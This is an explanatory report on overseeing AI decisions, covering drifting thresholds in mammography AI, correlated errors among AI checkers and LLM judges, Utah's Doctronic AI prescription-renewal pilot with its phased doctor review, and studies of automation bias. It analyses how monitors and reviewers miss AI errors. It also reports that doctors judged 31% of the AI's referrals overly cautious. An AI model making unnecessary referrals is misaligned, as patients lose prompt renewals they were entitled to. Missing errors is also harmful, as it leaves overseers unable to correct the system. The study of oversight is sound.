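A threshold that worked on past cases can fail on new ones even if the AI still ranks cases just as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. The team had set the threshold using scans from 2016. On scans from 2023, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked cancerous scans above healthy ones about as well, with discrimination of 0.98 on both old and new scans, but a given score no longer meant the same thing.

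New equipment and software can have the same effect. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that giving each type of machine its own threshold cut the number of flagged scans by nearly a third. In *Performance across different versions*, the older version of one system gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. A clinic that installs such an update and keeps its old threshold in effect changes its policy on which scans a person checks.

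The London team noticed the problem quickly because the system flagged too many women. A shift in the other direction would be harder to notice, since it would send fewer cases to people and look like an improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from models that classify satellite images. On familiar images, setting aside the tenth of predictions with the lowest confidence raised the accuracy of the rest. As conditions became less familiar, that gain shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models it became a loss. The models were making mistakes with high confidence, which people would miss if they were sent only the low-confidence cases.

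Evidence is mixed on whether a threshold set for a language model on one task will work on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one multiple-choice test let through no answers on another for two of the models, Qwen and Gemma. People would then have to handle every question, which would mean more work but would not be dangerous. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a more successful transfer between two sets of factual writing tasks, with error rates broadly near their targets. An organisation can't assume that either result will hold for its own work.

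Auditing a random sample of the outputs that reviewers would otherwise skip can catch the AI's confident mistakes. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 prescription renewals, and reviewers check only the 200 it is least sure about, which contain 16 errors. A newly discovered drug interaction then adds 20 errors to the other 800, doubling the total from 20 to 40. The reviewers still see the same 16 errors. They would notice the change only by checking some of the other 800, and finding rare errors takes a large sample.

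### What people add on doubtful cases

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) turns this into a rule for true-or-false decisions. Suppose a calibrated AI puts the chance that a statement is true at x. A decision that follows the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide the case if people who see x are right less often than that, and a person should decide it otherwise.

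To estimate V(x), the researchers recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024. Each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, with bonuses for accuracy and permission to search the web. They also saw the probability that GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave to each statement being true. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, which was better than GPT-4o alone. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

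People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided. In the study, this reduced effort did only modest damage to the quality of people's own judgements. It would matter more if the AI made confident mistakes, because people would check least carefully where the AI was most misleading.

In September 2024 the researchers tested several ways of dividing the work on about 2,000 other participants.

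| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident produced nearly all of the available gain. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

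The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would change with a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. It would be right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone, so people would add very little. These figures are predictions based on the 2024 participants' behaviour, not results of a new experiment. The answer key may also understate the model's accuracy. The researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the key.

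Specialists might add more than these untrained participants did. They may also respond differently to the AI, since earlier research cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions but did not overrate their own judgement. The bigger obstacle for expert decisions is that the method needs a calibrated AI. Agarwal and colleagues call this "a fairly weak requirement" because an organisation can recalibrate its system on a sample of cases with known answers. Fact-checkers can get such a sample, but a bank has none for the applicants it refused.

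### Using a second AI as the checker

An AI checker could review outputs far more cheaply than a person. Suppose it costs $1 per decision and catches 60% of errors, the same share as the human reviewer. Using it to check every output would cost the organisation $8 per decision and society $26, which is better than every option in the first table. Adding another such checker, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would cut the remaining errors from 8 per 1,000 to 3.2.

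An AI checker is most likely to be reliable when checking is easier than doing the work, or when it has information the first AI lacked. For instance, it can compare a quotation in a brief with its source without writing the brief itself. On harder judgements, the checker may make the same mistakes as the first AI.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overestimated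 the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding more models to a panel helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k models' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were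 right only 90.9% of the time, so agreement between models is a weaker sign of accuracy than it appears. The choice of items may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

Repeated checks have the same problem. Suppose a checker misses 40% of errors on average. If each check independently has a 40% chance of missing any given error, two checks miss 16% of errors. But if the checker always misses the same 40% and always catches the rest, even ten checks miss 40%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the cases in between. In one example, half of the original answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and correct answers always pass. After five independent checks, 0.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a correlation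 of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% would be wrong, because each check removes the errors that are easiest to spot and leaves the harder ones for later checks. These results are theoretical, with tests on simulated data.

AI checkers can also miss a larger share of errors as the models they check improve. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, 2026) gave models maths problems and hid the correct answers from the AI checker. The same checker missed 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a much larger model, whose mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, replacing a cheap checker with a stronger one cut the share of missed errors from 42% to about 5%, but the stronger checker rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Sending every rejected answer to a person or an expensive model would cancel much of the saving.

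The same experiments show why an organisation shouldn't use its AI checker to measure the error rate of its system. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrected versions of the answers that the checker had rejected. The error rate among answers that reached users stayed at about 3% when measured by the checker, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The experiments used small, older models and a single training run, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems. However, any measure that relies on the checker will leave out the errors the checker misses.

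Han recommends using a checker with a different model family, type of data or source of evidence instead of adding more of the same kind. Kohli's panel already covered seven model families, so new evidence is probably the most useful of the three. A second language model may accept a precedent that the first one invented, but a search of a legal database will show that the case does not exist. Likewise, looking up a patient's latest kidney test can stop a prescription renewal that two models would have approved without it.

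## Withdrawing review in stages: AI prescription renewals in Utah

An organisation can also have people check every output at first, then fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026 it launched the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that also runs a medical chatbot.

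### What the state allowed

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the state's licensing division will not treat this as unlawful practice. The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Once renewals are no longer reviewed before they are issued, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has not looked at it. Patients keep their right to sue.

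The agreement covers 192 drugs, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and methotrexate is not on the list. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

To get a renewal, a patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software reads the photograph and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends the renewal to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. It refers complicated or doubtful cases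 to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The system's weak point is its limited access to the patient's medical history. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their blood pressure, test results or doctors' notes. If a patient's kidneys have weakened since the last blood test, the AI may not have that information unless the patient knows and mentions it. The patient's usual doctor might know, but Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reported that the system does not alert that doctor to the renewal.

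### The stages and the pass marks

Schedule B of the agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) described the first phase as covering 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much larger test than the one in the agreement. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be far fewer than the agreement sets out.

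Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass marks, so officials have to judge whether the results are good enough to move to the next phase. In the first phase, Doctronic must measure the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are, and how long a renewal takes. None of these measures is a count of patients harmed, although Doctronic must separately report any harm it learns of.

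Utah set firmer rules for Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the company's AI to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The AI cannot renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must refer a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

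Nolla Health's pilot began in the autumn of 2026 and goes further than either, because its AI issues first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only creams and similar treatments for non-severe acne. The pilot's stages are shorter, which seems reasonable given the lower stakes.

| | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks | Required agreement |
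|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month | None stated |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily reviews | Weekly sample | None reported |

Once doctors review renewals only after they are issued, a doctor who spots a mistake has to reach the patient before the mistake does harm. A day's delay matters little for most long-term drugs, but it could matter a great deal for a patient on a blood thinner who has started bleeding.

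### The first results

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious and agreed with the rest. Overall, doctors agreed with the AI's choice in about 85% of cases.

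A second doctor then reviewed the recommended renewals that the first had not approved. In 97% of all cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the AI, because reviewing only the rejected cases can raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the cases that the first approved, they might have rejected some, and both doctors would have approved at most 91% of the renewals.

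Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion Health's first pass mark, although the state may count agreement differently in the two pilots. Both are also well below the 99.2% that Doctronic cited in its proposal before the launch. That figure came from a study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, that compared the AI's treatment plans with doctors' in 500 urgent-care consultations. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that state officials had quoted a figure of more than 99%, which probably came from the same study. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study was weak evidence about renewing long-term drugs.

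The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company has a strong interest in high agreement between them and the AI. It charges $4 for a renewal, according to Medical Economics. If each review cost $20, as in the earlier example, the company would lose money on every prescription until the first phase ended. The doctors weren't necessarily lenient, since they questioned one in eleven of the renewals the AI recommended. But an outside reviewer would have less reason to give the AI the benefit of the doubt.

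After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

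The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists third-party validation of Doctronic's reported data as one of several improvements to the pilot. The evaluators had apparently published no findings by early December 2026.

### How much 250 cases can show

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1.2%, because a system with that error rate would get through 250 cases without an error about 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. At that rate, a system handling 100,000 renewals a year would make about 1,200 errors.

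When the sample does contain errors or disagreements, the limit is higher. The table uses the same approximation (the Poisson distribution) throughout.

| Found in the sample | Highest true rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 in 250 | 1.2% |
| 4 in 250 | 3.7% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 9 in 1,000 | 1.6% |

Legion Health's system can pass the first test with at most four disagreements in 250 cases, and the second with at most nine in 1,000. The first test is a rough filter. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing by luck, and one with a rate of 1% has about an 11% chance of failing. The second test is more demanding, but by then patients may already have the tablets when a doctor reads the case.

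These limits are too favorable to Doctronic for two reasons. First, its most dangerous mistake is to approve a renewal it should have refused, and the cases it refers to a doctor provide no evidence about how often it does this. If 250 patients make one request each and the AI approves 72%, doctors see only 180 approvals. Even if they found no wrong approvals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.7%. Second, doctors miss some wrong approvals. If they catch 60% of them, as in the earlier example, the limit rises to about 2.8%.

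The first two phases provide almost no evidence about rare but severe harm. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 puts a patient in hospital. If the 1,250 patients in those phases had one renewal each, there would be an 88% chance of no such case. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require the roughly 30,000 reviews calculated earlier. In the third phase, when reviewers check 5–10% of renewals, reaching that number would take between 300,000 and 600,000 renewals. If reviewers checked only 10% of the 1,000 cases in the second phase, it would provide 100 reviews and add very little evidence.

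It would be impractical for Utah to require 30,000 reviewed cases before letting any company proceed. The state could more realistically use small samples to detect common mistakes, and keep drugs that can do severe harm off the list or under full review. It has partly done this, but the agreement applies the same phased schedule to all 192 drugs.

### Why high agreement can hide harm

The 97% figure measures how often doctors thought a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the patient with weak kidneys told the AI that nothing had changed, the AI might recommend renewal, and a doctor reviewing the same answers might agree. The case would count as agreement even though the decision was wrong. Having more doctors read the same answers would not help.

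Disagreement can also make the AI look more harmful than it is. A doctor may ask for a blood test before renewing, and if the result is normal, the AI's recommendation was harmless. The state's slides for the medical board report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is a sensible test of whether the AI judges cases as doctors do, but it doesn't measure what happened to the patients.

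The state could learn more from two checks that Schedule B does not provide for. It could arrange new blood tests for a random sample of patients after their renewals, which would reveal some of the cases in which the AI and the doctor were both wrong. It could also compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

Pooling different drugs makes the evidence weaker still. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals spread evenly over 192 drugs, they would see most drugs only once. In practice, common drugs make up most renewals. Suppose none of the 250 renewals is wrong and ten of them are for blood thinners. The error rate for all drugs together is probably below 1.2%, but the rate for blood thinners alone could be as high as 26%.

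Reviewing 250 renewals in each class, as Medical Economics described, would only partly solve the problem. The list has nine classes of drugs, and the cardiovascular class originally included both amlodipine, a common blood pressure tablet, and flecainide, a riskier drug for irregular heartbeats. A good record on amlodipine would have made flecainide look safe. Testing each drug on 250 renewals would avoid this, but it would take 48,000 reviews.

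Several renewals for the same patient are also less informative than the same number for different patients. If the AI doesn't know about a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

Updates can also undermine the evidence, as in breast screening. Suppose doctors find no errors in 250 cases, but Doctronic changed the model after the first 200. If the change was large enough to make the old results irrelevant, only 50 cases count, and the error rate could be as high as 6%. Schedule B provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, but it has no rule that a major update restarts the count. Restarting after every small correction would be excessive. A reasonable compromise would be to run the new version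 on old cases and have doctors review the ones where its decision changed.

Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of the AI's referrals too cautious. Of every 100 requests, the AI refers 28, and doctors consider about nine of those referrals unnecessary. If the company could identify those nine, approvals would rise to 81% with little added risk. If it could not, and approved half of the 28 at random, about ten of the 14 new approvals would be cases that doctors thought they needed to see. The existing reviews of approved renewals provide no evidence about such cases.

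### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. They had learned of the pilot only after it had started. They argued that a clinician needs to reassess each renewal, and that the state should have had people with medical backgrounds review the proposal first.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They noted that the board's role is advisory and invited it to examine the data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics". This was a good answer to the claim that patients were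 in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main objection, which concerns what happens when doctors stop checking every case. Agreement rates cannot show that, for the reasons above. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

National medical bodies supported the board to varying degrees. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In a June letter to the board, the 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) expressed concern about the pilot and urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The physicians' clinical argument could still be right even though they have a financial interest in keeping this work.

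Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, was more measured. Her commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the review of the first 250 patients, but criticises the thin evidence behind the launch and the lack, at that time, of a plan for independent evaluation. TechTarget reports that she also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she said that most of the drugs are low-risk and that she worries more about "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use soon leads to much wider ones. The state later started an evaluation and named Mello to its advisory group on healthcare AI.

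Some of the criticism led to changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for several other drugs. For instance, before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding and planned surgery, and the patient would need current laboratory results on file. The memo also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that shielded the company from malpractice liability. The state's slides show that one drug has come off the list and that the terms have changed.

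To address the missing medical records, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a free video appointment. As a compromise, it decided that Doctronic should only recommend these steps and record why patients decline. A strict requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

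The office's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often no more careful than the AI's. Covering doctors go through queues of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's approval. The memo concedes, however, that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other information, such as a face-to-face conversation, and that missing records matter most for long-term conditions, which Doctronic handles. The pilot does not measure how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so the comparison is plausible but untested.

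The memo is less convincing when it argues that records matter less because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It also says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs, and that a full record can supply thyroid test results. Metformin and levothyroxine, the standard thyroid drug, are both on the list.

Doctronic's founders argue that leaving things as they are is the bigger danger. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes their estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions, and that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. Some of Doctronic's patients would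 have got a renewal without the pilot, perhaps later or through one of the company's $39 video visits. The pilot could still help people a lot if they would otherwise run out of tablets, but the state has not yet shown how many such people the pilot has reached.

### The pilot at the end of 2026

The Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah's AI prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In October Utah approved three more health pilots. One of them, Nolla Health's, could lead to care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). Stevens' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that this time the state announced outside evaluators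 along with the pilots.

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in August, seven months after launch. Its 12-month term began when the agreement was signed, more than two months before the public announcement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla Health, avoids this by starting the term when patients can use the product. Doctronic's original term ended in late October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on 1 December. The state has presumably granted the single extension of up to 12 months that the agreement allows.

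On 24 November the same state office published a draft bill that would affect the later phases. Under the draft, neither checking a sample of outputs nor checking them after they reach the patient would count as "meaningful review". AI systems that prescribe without meaningful review could operate only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's. If the bill passed in that form, Doctronic would need either a new agreement or a doctor to review every renewal before it is issued, even after completing all three phases successfully.

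## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

In several experiments, doctors caught far fewer than the 60% of AI errors assumed in the calculations so far. To correct an error, a reviewer must have information that the AI lacked or misread, notice that the output conflicts with it, and change the output.

A second opinion is more useful when it draws on separate information, as an example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the same patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both relied on the same test result, the second flag adds little. The doctors in the Utah pilot faced this problem because they judged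 renewals on the information the AI had gathered.

Reviewers who notice an AI error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and also saw an AI's ratings, some of which researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed less with the wrong ratings than with the sound ones, but they changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a sound AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%).

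Doctors can miss many AI errors even when errors are fairly common. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one faulty message. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a detection rate of between a quarter and a third for both omissions and factual errors.

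A rate that low would change the earlier cost comparison. If the reviewer caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, a $20 review would prevent only $18 of harm on average (30% × 2% × $3,000), so even society as a whole would be slightly better off without the review.

### Rare errors, limited time and seeing the answer first

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which people compared pairs of faces. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results for trained radiologists and airport screeners.

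A more accurate AI can therefore make its reviewers less effective. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people checked boxes that a simulated model had drawn around letters. As the model improved, they became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. The total number of missed errors can still fall. At the rates in the face experiment, people would miss 125 mismatches per 1,000 pairs when half were mismatched and about 50 when a tenth were. But each review would prevent less harm, so its cost would be harder to justify.

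Time pressure limits how much of an output a reviewer can check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI reviewer that had to look up figures in company accounts to check drafts with planted errors. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Human reviewers may prioritize their checks differently, but they will also miss an error if they don't have time to look up the figure that reveals it.

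Extra time does not always help. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not remove the effect of rare targets. Reviewers may also choose to spend less time, as participants in the fact-checking study did when the AI was certain.

Seeing the AI's answer first can bias a reviewer towards it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, is called automation bias.

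The obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. On findings that experts usually agree about, the results were:

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first judgement |
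|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit a plausible trade-off. Radiologists who committed first resisted the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with it. Across all findings, the AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for the first group and 90% for the second. Committing first is therefore most useful when the AI's mistakes are common or especially dangerous.

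### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how much wrong advice from a language model harms doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors took part between June and August 2025, after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

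Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. The flawed-advice group's averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

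The trial probably overstates how much wrong advice harms a doctor compared with no advice. The comparison group had correct answers available, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit of those answers. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what each doctor would have decided alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

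The physicians did less well as a check on CORA. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions CORA got wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right.

Citations may have made CORA's mistakes more persuasive. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. Citations were not assigned at random, so physicians already convinced by an answer may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, a reviewer who checks only whether a source seems to support an answer can miss that the answer is wrong.

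Warnings can help reviewers catch AI errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gives doctors a reason to look harder at particular cases, but it would probably stay green for mistakes that all the models share.

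### Radiologists and an AI that flags lung clots

Hospital records can show how reviewers behave over years of real work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30% of patients die without treatment, and fewer than 10% die with it. The study covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system, which introduced an AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI flags a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, shows an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area. The alert usually arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan, so it works as a second opinion.

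Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. Agreement across all scans was 96.7%, which is high mainly because most scans show no clot. The AI flagged only about 11% of scans, so a radiologist who never diagnosed a clot would have agreed with it on 89%.

When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists disagreed in 30% of cases in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

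The fall may reflect learning, if radiologists distrusted the new system at first, then saw that many of the flags they rejected were right and adjusted. It may also reflect growing deference, if they examined flagged scans less critically or came to trust the AI over their own reading. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The mix of readers also changed as more sites adopted the system.

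Differences between radiologists do not establish whether they deferred to the AI. By year five the median radiologist rejected no flags, which could reflect deference or the small number of flags each radiologist saw. A radiologist reading the median number of scans would see only about seven flags a year, and someone who rejected 12% of flags on average would have about a 40% chance of rejecting none of those seven. Among the radiologists who disagreed most, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30%, then rose to about 50%.

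Death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the AI, but the fall in rejections affected about 2% of scans, too few for moderate harm or benefit to show up clearly in overall mortality.

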